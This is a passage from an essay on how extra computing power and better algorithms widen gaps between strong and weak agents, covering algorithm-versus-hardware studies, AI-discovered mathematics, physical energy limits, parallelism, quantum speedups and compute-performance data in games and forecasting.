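To find out what is typical, Sherry and Thompson traced their 113 algorithm families through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. For each family, they calculated how many problems the latest algorithm could solve in the time the first took to solve one, and converted this into a yearly rate. They compared these rates with the growth in processor speed on a standard test between 1978 and 2017.

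Just under half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all, even for large problems. Another 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year, mostly because a polynomial method replaced an exponential one. One such problem is arranging a sorted list as a tree so that the items people look up most often are the quickest to find. Trying every arrangement takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth found a method that takes on the order of n² steps. The same year, T. C. Hu and Alan Tucker found one that takes on the order of n·log(n) steps for trees that keep every item at the end of a branch.

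Algorithms improved faster than hardware in 18 per cent of families for problems with a thousand items, 30 per cent at a million and 43 per cent at a billion. The median family improved by 6, 15 and 28 per cent a year at those sizes, and outpaced hardware only at about a trillion items. A strong agent therefore tends to gain more from algorithmic progress than a weak one, because it works on larger problems.

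Hardware also improved more steadily than algorithms. Algorithm families averaged only 1.44 improvements after their first algorithm, and some of these were enormous. An agent that buys processors knows roughly what it will get, while an agent that looks for a better algorithm may find nothing for decades. Improvements also became rarer after the 1970s. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms were already optimal, or that researchers had run out of easier ideas.

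These figures ignore constant factors, which made almost no difference in the families that Sherry and Thompson could check. Only 11 per cent of the papers state the number of steps, so they often had to work out the number from the published descriptions. Counting Sort, for example, goes through its data four times, so they counted 4n steps. When a polynomial method replaced an exponential one, the constant fell by 28 per cent on average.

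The study counts an algorithm as an improvement only if it gives exact answers and lowers the worst-case growth rate. Clause learning would not qualify, because it can still take exponential time. The results therefore miss much of the practical progress on NP-hard problems.

### Old programs on new machines

Fichte and colleagues measured that kind of progress for satisfiability. They ran six programs, three dating from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer. Each program had 900 seconds to solve each of 200 formulas. The table shows how many it solved.

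| Program | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSAT (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The newer programs solved an average of 94 formulas on the old computer, while the older programs solved an average of 80 on the new computer. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware.

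Better algorithms also made the extra hardware more useful. Moving to the new computer let the older programs solve 27 more formulas on average and the newer programs 97 more. Grasp gained only three. The newer programs may also have benefited from design choices that suit modern processors, and Fichte and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can completely separate progress in algorithms from progress in hardware.

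They also warn that the results might differ for other formulas. They left out many recent competition formulas because they were too large for the old computer, and they may have overlooked some good older programs. BerkMin, a successful program of the period, is available only in a form that no longer runs on modern systems. The newer programs on the new computer could solve nearly all the formulas, so the test may also understate what the two kinds of progress achieve together.

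The experiment is less informative about agents with a very large R. The clock speeds of the two computers differ by a factor of less than six, although the newer processor also does more in each tick. Fichte and colleagues excluded programs that run on many processors at once, because the old computer could not have used them properly. The experiment therefore does not measure the effect of having more processors, which is a data centre's main advantage over a laptop.

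### Turning computing power into better methods

An agent with plenty of hardware can use it to search for algorithms, and a larger budget lets it test more candidates. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, does this for problems where a program can score the candidates automatically. A person supplies the scoring program and an initial solution in code. Language models then propose changes, the scoring program tests each new version, and AlphaEvolve builds on the best ones.

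AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 when Strassen's method is used twice. Applied repeatedly to larger matrices, the new method lowers the exponent from 2.807 to 2.792, so a million times the budget increases the largest solvable size by a factor of 141 instead of 137. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about three quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth.

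AlphaEvolve's most useful results were improvements to Google's own operations. A new rule for assigning jobs to computers recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing capacity. AlphaEvolve also sped up one part of Gemini's training program by 23 per cent, which shortened training by 1 per cent. Because AlphaEvolve itself uses Gemini models, this is a small case of an AI improving its own development. If every new version cut training time by another 1 per cent, halving it would take about 70 rounds.

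The same percentage saving in computation is worth more to an agent with more hardware. A saving of 0.7 per cent is equivalent to 7,000 extra computers for an agent that has a million, but to less than one for an agent that has 100. A search that uses a lot of resources to find a small improvement can therefore save more than it uses only if the agent has enough hardware to apply the improvement to.

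AI-found results went well beyond savings of a few per cent in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, according to The Information's *How OpenAI Beat Math*. Many of the papers lowered growth rates that had not changed for decades, but that did not make the results useful. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, writes as vitalik.eth in *What AI math is like* (2026) that most of the recent algorithms look galactic, meaning that they are faster only on inputs too large to occur in practice.

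Whole-number multiplication is an extreme case. The best earlier method took on the order of n·log(n) steps for n-bit numbers, and most experts thought this was optimal. According to Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records, OpenAI's first improvement lowered the exponent of the logarithm from 1 to about 1 − 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵. Even if the new method had the same constant factor as the old one, it would save about one step in 10⁵⁴ when multiplying two numbers with as many digits as the observable universe has atoms. Later work has lowered the exponent further.

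Another example is Subset Sum, the problem of deciding whether some of n given numbers add up to a target. The textbook method takes about 2^(0.5n) steps, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists a new one that takes about 2^(0.49n). If the constant factors were equal, a computer that could handle 100 numbers with the textbook method could handle 102 in the same time with the new one, which is the same gain as doubling the hardware and keeping the textbook method.

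Some problems limit how much better methods can help. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) explains that any method that multiplies two n × n matrices using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications and divisions. For matrices with 10,000 rows, this minimum is 500 million, while the schoolbook method uses a trillion. A better method of this kind can therefore reduce the number by a factor of at most 2,000, however much computing power an agent spends looking for it. Nobody has proved a similar limit for Boolean circuits, which can work on the individual bits of the numbers.

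The fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, takes on the order of N·log(N) steps for N samples. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes a November result showing that the minimum is close to N·√log(N) for methods that only add weighted values together. For a billion samples, a method at that minimum would take about 5.5 times fewer steps if the constants were equal. An agent could get the same speed-up by buying more processors, because the work is easy to divide.

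### A new algorithm for linear programming

Linear programming is the problem of choosing the quantities that give the best total result within certain limits, when the result and the limits depend on the quantities in fixed proportions. A bakery might use it to decide how many loaves and cakes to make with a given amount of flour and oven time. The possible plans form a polyhedron, a shape with flat faces in any number of dimensions, and the best plan is at one of its corners. The simplex method, invented by George Dantzig in the 1940s, starts at one corner and keeps moving along edges to better corners until it can find no improvement.

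The number of moves depends partly on how far apart the corners are. A 20-dimensional cube has more than a million corners, but any two are at most 20 moves apart. In 1957 Warren Hirsch conjectured that the number of moves needed is at most the number of faces minus the number of dimensions, which is 40 − 20 = 20 for this cube. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded Hirsch's limit by only 5 per cent. Mathematicians then turned to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, that the number of moves needed never exceeds some polynomial in the numbers of faces and dimensions.

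OpenAI's AI disproved the conjecture in November 2026, as Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*. The proof constructs polyhedra for which the required number of moves grows faster than any polynomial. Therefore, no version of the simplex method that moves only along edges between exact corners can solve every problem in polynomial time.

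This lower bound does not limit real programs. Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* gives the dimension of the smallest polyhedron in the construction as 10^(10¹⁹). Real simplex programs also don't stay on the exact edges. They often change the constraints very slightly before solving, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that simplex methods that do this can run in polynomial time.

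Another way around the bound is to cut through the interior. *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (Natura, 2026) allows moves in any direction that could become an edge if the limits changed. For a problem with m equations, a path between any two corners then needs at most on the order of m²·log(m) moves. The proof shows that these short paths exist, but not how to find them quickly.

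On the same day as the Hirsch disproof, OpenAI released an algorithm that solves every linear program in strongly polynomial time. Leonid Khachiyan had used the ellipsoid method in 1979 to show that linear programming is in P. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar introduced a faster interior-point method, which moves through the inside of the polyhedron. With both methods, the guaranteed limit on the number of arithmetic operations rises with the number of digits in the data. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the limit depends only on the numbers of variables and constraints. Finding such an algorithm was the ninth problem on Stephen Smale's list of major open problems in mathematics. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that the new algorithm makes no random choices.

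The new algorithm is unlikely to be faster in practice than the simplex or interior-point methods, which already work well on ordinary problems because the numbers have few enough digits. Its guarantee helps most when the data contain extremely long numbers. This is rare, but scheduling a project to maximise its value when later payments count for less can produce linear programs with exponentially long numbers.

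Linear programming also shows that an algorithm with a better guarantee is not always faster in practice. The ellipsoid method was the first with a polynomial guarantee, but it was too slow to replace the simplex method, which had no such guarantee. In Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025), Huiberts says of the simplex method that "nobody's seen it not be fast". Recht recalls that Jack Edmonds warned in 1965 against applying his own definition of a good algorithm too rigidly, and mentioned the simplex method as one whose quality was still an open question.

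A strong agent might gain more from having the AI that found these algorithms than from the algorithms themselves. Faisal notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing power the Hirsch disproof took or how much people guided the AI, so outsiders cannot work out how much hardware it takes to produce a better method.

### Who can use a better method

An algorithm, unlike a data centre, can be copied at almost no cost, so the effect of a better method on two agents depends on which of them have it. Suppose the weak agent can run 10⁹ steps and the strong agent 10¹⁵, and a new method takes n·log₂(n) steps instead of n². The table gives the largest problem size each agent can solve, with the constants set to 1.

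| Who has the new method | Weak agent | Strong agent | Strong agent's size divided by weak agent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 32,000 | 32 million | 1,000 |
| Only the strong agent | 32,000 | 23 trillion | 710 million |
| Both | 40 million | 23 trillion | 570,000 |
| Only the weak agent | 40 million | 32 million | 0.8 |

The gap is by far the widest when the strong agent keeps the method secret. Publishing it would let the weak agent solve larger instances than the strong agent could before. But the ratio would still be 570 times what it was when neither had the method, because a lower growth rate makes extra hardware more useful.

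Whether publication helps the weak agent catch up therefore depends on the task. If both agents only need to process 10 million records, the new method lets the weak agent do everything the strong one can. If they compete to process as many records as possible, the method leaves the weak agent further behind in relative terms. When a new method lowers only the base of an exponential running time, publication doesn't change the ratio between the largest problem sizes the two agents can handle, because the base cancels out.

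Companies can keep useful methods secret for some time. Google had been using AlphaEvolve's rule for assigning jobs for more than a year when it announced AlphaEvolve. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the methods behind the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December 2026. Fichte and colleagues found that the developers of some early satisfiability programs had never released their source code.

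A secret method may not remain exclusive, because a rival can find it independently. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced refutations of the exponential time hypothesis on the same day. According to Aaronson, they also released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day in November. This timing suggests that a lead over a similarly equipped rival can be short, although one announcement may have prompted the other, so it is unclear how long either company had its result. An agent with much less hardware might take far longer to find the same method.

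Other researchers can quickly simplify a published method, although publication does not make it immediately usable by everyone. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days of the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, according to Computational Complexity. AI can also help people understand published work. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026), Harvey, who co-discovered the method that OpenAI's algorithm improved on, credits long discussions with Claude Fable 5.1, a publicly available model, for help in understanding the new algorithm.

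OpenAI published the October papers but not the model that produced them, so other agents received the algorithms but not the tool for finding more. Harvey expects the public to have access to a model of similar ability soon, expensive at first and later cheap or even free. A weak agent could then search for new algorithms too, but its hardware would still limit how many attempts it could make.

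## Energy, hardware and the largest possible difference in resources

Searching for better algorithms and running them both take energy. Physics sets a minimum for part of that energy, so one can convert an agent's energy supply into a number of computing steps and estimate how large R could ever become.

### Landauer's principle

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must release heat whenever it erases information. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever its value was before. The memory then has one possible state instead of two, so its disorder has fallen. By the second law of thermodynamics, total disorder cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much disorder as the memory lost, which they do by absorbing heat. The minimum heat for each erased bit is

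E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A single joule, roughly the energy it takes to lift an apple by a metre, would be enough for 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

Ordinary logic gates erase information constantly. If an AND gate outputs 0, its inputs could have been 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, and the gate keeps no record of which. A NOT gate erases nothing, because its output determines its input.

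Cooling the computer does not reduce the minimum total energy needed for an erasure. An erasure at 30 kelvins releases a tenth as much heat as one at 300, but a refrigerator must then pump that heat into a room at 300 kelvins. Even a perfect refrigerator would use nine joules of work for every joule of heat it removed, so the total would equal the room-temperature minimum.

The formula assumes that the bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1. Condon, Doty and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits*, give a more general rule, in which the minimum energy depends on how uncertain the bit's value was. For a bit that is 0 nine times out of ten, the minimum is 47 per cent of what the formula gives. They also point out that the energy can be recovered. For example, a single particle in a cylinder can store a bit, with the top half standing for 1 and the bottom half for 0. Pushing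 a piston slowly down to the halfway point erases the bit, and letting the piston slowly back up returns the work, but pushing it quickly wastes some of the work permanently.

Real erasures are fast and must also be reliable. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) reviews research on erasures whose control signals look the same forwards and backwards in time. These erasures require more energy than kT ln 2, and the energy required grows without limit as the chance of an error approaches zero.

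### How far present chips are from the limit

Switching one logic gate in a present-day chip takes between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). That is between 35,000 and 35 million times Landauer's minimum. Sending one bit across a chip takes even more energy, about 6 × 10⁻¹³ joules, and sending it to another chip takes up to 10⁻¹¹ joules.

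Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient CMOS chips, the standard kind, could eventually become. They considered the two largest costs:

- Transistors have to store enough energy that random heat rarely flips them. The estimate allows roughly 10 to 350 times Landauer's minimum for each switch, and 30 to 3,000 switches for one operation on 4-bit numbers.
- The wires between transistors have to charge up each time they carry a signal. The energy depends on their length, on the square of the voltage, and on a property called capacitance, which has barely improved per centimetre of wire since 2007.

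The central estimate is a ceiling on energy efficiency of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, performs about 1.4 × 10¹² sixteen-bit operations per joule. A 16-bit multiplication takes about 16 times as much work as a 4-bit one, so the ceiling is about 200 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation in the estimate is about a factor of five in either direction.

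Graphics chips had been doubling in efficiency about every 2.7 years. At that rate, they would go from the H100 to this ceiling in about 21 years. But if a problem with n items takes 2ⁿ steps, that 200-fold gain adds only seven items to the largest size an agent can solve. To get much further, an agent would need more energy or a different type of chip. The ceiling does not apply to optical chips or to reversible ones, which avoid throwing away the energy stored in their transistors.

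### One year of energy

The table shows how many bits different power supplies could erase in a year at room temperature if every erasure used exactly kT ln 2 of energy. The last two columns compare each power supply with that of a human brain, assuming one erasure per step.

| Power supply | Power | Erasures in a year | Size gained at 2ⁿ steps | Size gained at n² steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 20 watts | 2⁹⁷ | – | – |
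| Colossus 2, an AI data centre | 946 megawatts | 2¹²³ | + 25 | × 6,900 |
| All data centres in 2025 | 55 gigawatts | 2¹²⁹ | + 31 | × 53,000 |
| The Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts | 2¹⁸¹ | + 84 | × 4.4 trillion |

The figure for all data centres comes from an International Energy Agency estimate, which Condon and colleagues cite, that they used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts a site that Anthropic and Amazon run in New Carlisle first, at about 1,037 megawatts, slightly ahead of Colossus 2 in Memphis. The New Carlisle site's capacity also gives about 2¹²³ erasures. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates these capacities partly from satellite images of cooling equipment. About 80 per cent of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and an error of that size would change the exponent by only about 0.5.

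For a problem that takes 2ⁿ steps, each doubling of energy raises the largest solvable size by one item. The Sun produces 2⁸⁴ times as much power as a brain uses, yet replacing a year of the brain's power with a year of the Sun's would raise that size only from 97 items to 181, which is less than double. The claim that hardness keeps strong and weak agents close is most convincing for problems like this. For a problem that takes n² steps, the same difference in power would let the strong agent solve instances trillions of times larger.

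These comparisons assume that all machines are equally efficient, so R is the ratio of their power supplies. If the strong agent gets a thousand times as many useful steps from each joule, R is a thousand times larger, and the strong agent's lead grows by ten items on a problem that takes 2ⁿ steps for n items. If the weak agent's hardware is a thousand times more efficient, that lead shrinks by ten items.

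Efficiency matters most when one of the agents is a person calculating by hand. A brain may process information using little energy, but people cannot direct most of that activity at an arbitrary calculation. Someone who did one arithmetic operation a second for a year would complete about 2²⁵. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the data centre has the computing power of 1.1 million H100s. If each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second, the data centre could complete about 2⁹⁵ in a year at full capacity. R is then about 10²¹, or 70 doublings, compared with only 25 in the table. The largest solvable size at 2ⁿ steps nearly quadruples, from about 25 to 95. Colossus 2 performs far fewer than 2¹²³ operations because each one switches many transistors, and each switch uses far more energy than Landauer's minimum.

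### A supernova and the universe

In *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* (1996), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier used a similar calculation to argue that no computer could ever try every 256-bit key. He imagined an ideal computer that spent all its energy counting, with none left to do anything with the numbers. A year of the Sun's output would let it run through every value of a 187-bit counter, and 32 years' output would let it count to 2¹⁹². A typical supernova releases about 10⁵¹ ergs (10⁴⁴ joules), not counting neutrinos, which is enough to run through every value of a 219-bit counter.

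Schneier's figure for the Sun is about 64 times the one in the table, mainly because his computer runs at 3.2 kelvins, which he gives as the temperature of the universe. A computer in deep space needs no refrigerator to reach that temperature. The lower temperature accounts for about six doublings.

Energy also limits how fast a computer can run, even if it erases nothing. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd applies a theorem of quantum mechanics by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin to show that a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. The system must contain this energy but does not have to use it up. If all the energy in a one-kilogram computer's mass, E = mc², were available for computation, it could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

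Lloyd does not suggest that anyone could build this computer. Its memory would resemble a plasma at about a billion degrees. It would also have to correct errors by erasing faulty bits, and even with one error in 10¹⁰ operations it would give off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, as much as the Sun. A kilogram of ordinary matter that stored one bit on each atomic nucleus might perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second, which is still 63 doublings beyond Colossus 2.

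Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* applies the same theorem to all the matter whose light has had time to reach us. Multiplying that matter's energy by the age of the universe gives at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang, or 2³⁹⁹, on about 10⁹⁰ bits. At one operation per candidate, a computer using all that matter since the Big Bang could have searched every combination of 399 binary variables, about four times the 97 that a 20-watt machine could handle in a year at Landauer's limit. The 10¹²⁰ operations are also fewer than the 10¹²⁵ gates that Stockmeyer and Meyer's theorem says a circuit must exceed to decide WS1S sentences of up to 610 symbols.

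Waiting longer would help only up to a point, because the expansion of the universe is accelerating and the parts of a very large computer would eventually move too far apart to exchange signals. Aaronson, in *PHYS771 Lecture 20*, says that this limits any computation to about 10¹²² bits of memory. He notes that one could argue such a limit makes complexity theory trivial, since asymptotic growth means nothing if instances cannot grow for ever. He responds by treating the strength of the accelerating expansion as a variable and asking how the set of solvable problems changes with it.

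### Computing without erasing

Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, but not for computation itself. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can perform any calculation without erasing anything. To do this, it needs gates whose outputs always determine their inputs. The Toffoli gate, for example, leaves two bits unchanged and flips a third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends as the AND of the other two, and applying the gate again returns it to 0.

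Bennett's computer keeps every intermediate result. When it reaches the answer, it copies it and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns the rest of its memory to the original blank state. This only roughly doubles the number of steps, but the record of intermediate results grows with the length of the calculation. A calculation of 10¹⁵ steps could need room for about 10¹⁵ records.

Saving occasional checkpoints, which are complete copies of the computer's state, takes less memory. Suppose a calculation has two stages. The computer works out the first checkpoint, uses it to work out the second, and then undoes the first, which makes three moves instead of two. If the computer applies the same method to longer calculations, each extra checkpoint doubles the possible length but triples the number of moves. A calculation of about a million stages needs room for 21 checkpoints but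 takes 3.5 billion moves, over 3,000 times as many as calculating directly.

Reversible steps also lose some energy unless the computer runs extremely slowly. Thumann and Soloveichik (2026), in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, worked out how to minimize total energy when both reversible moves and erasures use some. Suppose erasing a checkpoint takes eight times as much energy as a reversible move, and the computer has room for four checkpoints. Erasing every old checkpoint uses nine units of energy per stage. The best schedule makes nine reversible moves and one erasure for every four stages, which averages 4.25 units per stage. Avoiding most erasures saves about half the energy in this example. If an erasure takes less energy than a reversible move, the best schedule erases every old checkpoint, and extra memory saves no energy.

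The extra time and memory needed for reversible computing also depend on the algorithm. In *Energy-Efficient Algorithms*, Demaine, Lynch and colleagues (2016) studied ways to find the shortest routes between every pair of places on a map. For 1,000 places, the standard Floyd–Warshall method stores about a million numbers, while a fully reversible version stores about a billion. Another method, based on an operation similar to matrix multiplication, can be modified to erase about a thousandth as many bits without needing noticeably more time or memory.

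Exhaustive search suits reversible computing particularly well. A computer can test one candidate, undo the test and move on to the next, so it needs no record of earlier candidates. In principle, a strong agent with enough time could search far more than 2¹²³ candidates with a year's power from Colossus 2. Condon and colleagues explain that a reversible computer with no energy pushing it forward would drift at random between earlier and later steps, and would take on the order of t² time to complete t steps. They also say that reversible hardware is not yet ready for widespread use.

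### Why a million processors are not a million times faster

Extra processors speed up only the parts of a job that can be divided among them. If a fraction s of the work must be done in sequence and p processors split the rest equally, the job runs 1/(s + (1 − s)/p) times as fast as on one processor, a formula known as Amdahl's law. If 1 per cent of the work is sequential, a million processors run the job only about 100 times as fast as one. For them to run it even 500,000 times as fast, no more than about one part in a million of the work can be sequential.

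In 1999 the cryptographer Ron Rivest published a puzzle whose steps had to be done almost entirely in sequence. It marked the 35th anniversary of MIT's computer science laboratory, and he designed it to take about 35 years to solve. Starting with 2, the solver had to square the number, divide the result by a 2,048-bit number, keep the remainder, and repeat about 80 trillion times. Each squaring needed the previous result, so a million computers could not share the squarings. Rivest could work out the answer quickly because he knew the factors of the 2,048-bit number, which gave him a shortcut.

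Rivest had allowed for computers becoming faster, but the puzzle lasted only 20 years. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in April 2019 after running one core of an ordinary desktop processor for about three and a half years. Another team, led by Simon Peffers, was close to finishing on a chip it had configured for squaring, which needed only about two months. Faster squaring therefore cut the time by a factor of about 20, although using many more processors would have made almost no difference.

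Processors that share a job have to communicate. Ho and colleagues calculate that light travels only 16 centimetres during one tick of an H100's clock, so a message between buildings a kilometre apart takes at least 6,000 ticks. Faster processors would go through more ticks during the same delay. In Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, each bit could change about ten billion times while a signal crossed the machine.

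Packing processors closer together shortens these delays but makes it harder to remove heat. Suppose an agent enlarges a solid block of processors to hold a million times as many at the same density. The new block is 100 times as wide and has 10,000 times the surface area, so each square centimetre of surface must carry away 100 times as much heat. To keep the heat per square centimetre the same, the agent has to make the block 1,000 times as wide as the original, and signals then take 1,000 times as long to cross it.

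Lloyd's speed limit also caps the total number of operations per second for a fixed amount of energy, regardless of how many gates share it. Dividing the energy among a million times as many gates makes each gate a million times slower.

This matters little for exhaustive search, because processors can test different candidates with almost no communication. The sequential part matters more for faster methods in which each step depends on the previous one.

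### What quantum computers change

A quantum computer can reduce the number of steps a problem takes, which gives its owner an advantage that R does not measure. The size of the advantage depends heavily on the problem.

Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm uses a quantum computer to speed up exhaustive search. The computer starts with an equal combination of all N candidates. Each candidate has an amplitude, a number whose square is the probability that a measurement gives that candidate. Every amplitude starts at 1/√N. Each round flips the sign of the correct candidate's amplitude and then reflects all the amplitudes about their average, which makes the correct one larger and the others slightly smaller. After about 0.79 × √N rounds, a measurement almost certainly gives the correct candidate. For 40 true/false variables, this takes about 820,000 rounds, while an ordinary search may have to test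 a trillion candidates.

Grover's algorithm replaces 2ⁿ steps with about 2^(n/2), which doubles the largest problem size an agent can solve. Researchers have proved that no quantum algorithm limited to testing candidates can improve on this by more than a constant factor. An agent can still do better by using the structure of a particular problem.

Quantum steps are likely to be slower than ordinary ones because quantum computers need a lot of error correction, and this would reduce the advantage. If each quantum step takes a million times as long, Grover's algorithm is only as fast as ordinary search at about 40 variables. At 80 variables, it is a million times faster.

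Grover's algorithm also gains less from extra processors than from extra time. If a million quantum computers each search a millionth of the candidates, each needs a thousandth as many rounds, so the search is only a thousand times faster. Using a million times as many processors for the same amount of time allows a search over 20 more variables, the same gain as for ordinary search, while running the same processor for a million times as long allows 40 more.

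If the candidates are items stored in different places, travel time can reduce the gain further. Aaronson gives the example of a robot searching a square grid of N locations. In each of the √N rounds, the robot has to gather information from across the grid, which takes about √N time, so the total is about N and the advantage disappears. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis reduced the time to slightly more than √N by dividing the grid into smaller and smaller regions.

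Factoring whole numbers favours quantum computers much more. Peter Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, finds factors by looking for a repeating pattern. Dividing 7, 7², 7³ and so on by 15, for example, gives the remainders 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat, so the period is 4. Raising 7 to half the period gives 49. Of the numbers on either side, 48 shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50 shares the factor 5. For large numbers, an ordinary computer takes far too long to find the period, but a quantum computer can find it in a polynomial number of steps.

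A larger budget helps an agent factor much larger numbers if it has a quantum computer. The number of steps in the number field sieve, the best published method for ordinary computers, grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the number, but slower than an exponential. With a million times the budget, an agent that could factor 1,024-bit numbers could factor roughly 1,650-bit ones. Standard versions of Shor's algorithm take on the order of n³ steps to factor an n-bit number, so the same increase would take a quantum agent from 1,024 bits to about 100,000. However, nobody has found a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for any NP-complete problem.

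### AI computing in 2026

By January 2026, the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Running at full speed for a year, they could perform about 2⁹⁹ sixteen-bit operations. Training a single large model takes a small part of that. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's language model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 2⁸⁹.

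Differences between countries are modest on this scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China. That gives an R of about seven, which increases the largest solvable size by fewer than three items if a problem takes 2ⁿ steps, and multiplies it by 2.7 if the problem takes n² steps.

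Epoch AI estimates that the computing power chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. The computing power of the largest single data centre has doubled faster, about every seven months since August 2024. An agent whose computing power doubled every nine months would have a million times as much after 15 years.

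Counting operations can understate this growth. Jason Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Capacity grew faster because newer chips run AI models better in ways that a count of arithmetic operations does not capture.

Energy is likely to slow this growth long before chips reach Landauer's limit. If total AI computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year from January 2026 to January 2030, it will grow about 46-fold. If chips keep doubling in efficiency every 2.7 years, their efficiency will grow less than threefold over the same period, so they would need about 16 times as much electricity. In January 2026 they could already draw more than 10 gigawatts, so by 2030 they would need more than 160, or about 1,400 terawatt-hours a year. The International Energy Agency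 projects only 950 terawatt-hours for all data centres in 2030. Growth will slow, efficiency will improve faster, or data centres will use much more electricity than the agency expects.

A similar calculation suggests how large R could become on Earth with conventional chips. If an agent wanted a million times the computing power of Colossus 2, chips at Ho and colleagues' ceiling would provide a factor of about 200. The remaining factor of 5,000 would have to come from more electricity, almost 5 terawatts in total. The world currently generates about 3.5 terawatts.

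## What extra computing power buys in games, forecasting and competition

Whether an agent would want that much electricity depends on how much the extra computing steps would improve its results. The argument's fourth premise is that solving a slightly larger problem improves results only slightly, and its fifth is that small gains stay small over time. Both premises concern results, such as games won or wells that strike oil, so measuring the largest problem an agent can solve cannot test them.

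### Measured gains in five fields

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, studied how results improved with computing power in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein structure prediction and oil exploration. For each field, they collected records of the computing power and performance of past systems, then fitted a straight line to performance against the base-10 logarithm of computing power. The slope is the average gain associated with a tenfold increase in computing power.

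| Field | Gain per tenfold increase | Data points | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 31 | 88% |
| Go | 246 rating points | 104 | 49% |
| Temperature three days ahead | error smaller by 0.33 °F | 22 | 94% |
| Protein structure | 6.7 points out of 100 | 5 | 87% |
| BP's exploratory offshore wells | 43 percentage points more successes | 33 | 85% |

A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that each equal improvement multiplies the computing required by the same factor. If the first third of a degree takes ten computers, the next takes a hundred and the one after that a thousand.

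Chess programs choose moves by looking ahead. If each player has 10 possible moves at each turn, looking four moves ahead means checking 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means checking a million. A hundred times the computation therefore adds two moves. If each extra move of look-ahead adds about the same number of rating points, the rating rises with the logarithm of the computation. The formula for problems that require exponentially more computation as they grow gives the same pattern, with search depth in place of instance size.

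Weather forecasting programs divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving the blocks' width in each dimension takes about eight times as much computing. By that rule, the European forecasting centre needed about 13,000 times as much to go from 210-kilometre blocks in 1979 to 9-kilometre ones in 2016. The computing needed grows only as the cube of the resolution, which cannot by itself explain the logarithmic gains. Each halving must also improve the forecast by roughly the same amount, as one would expect if small forecast errors grow exponentially.

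### How far the correlation supports a cause

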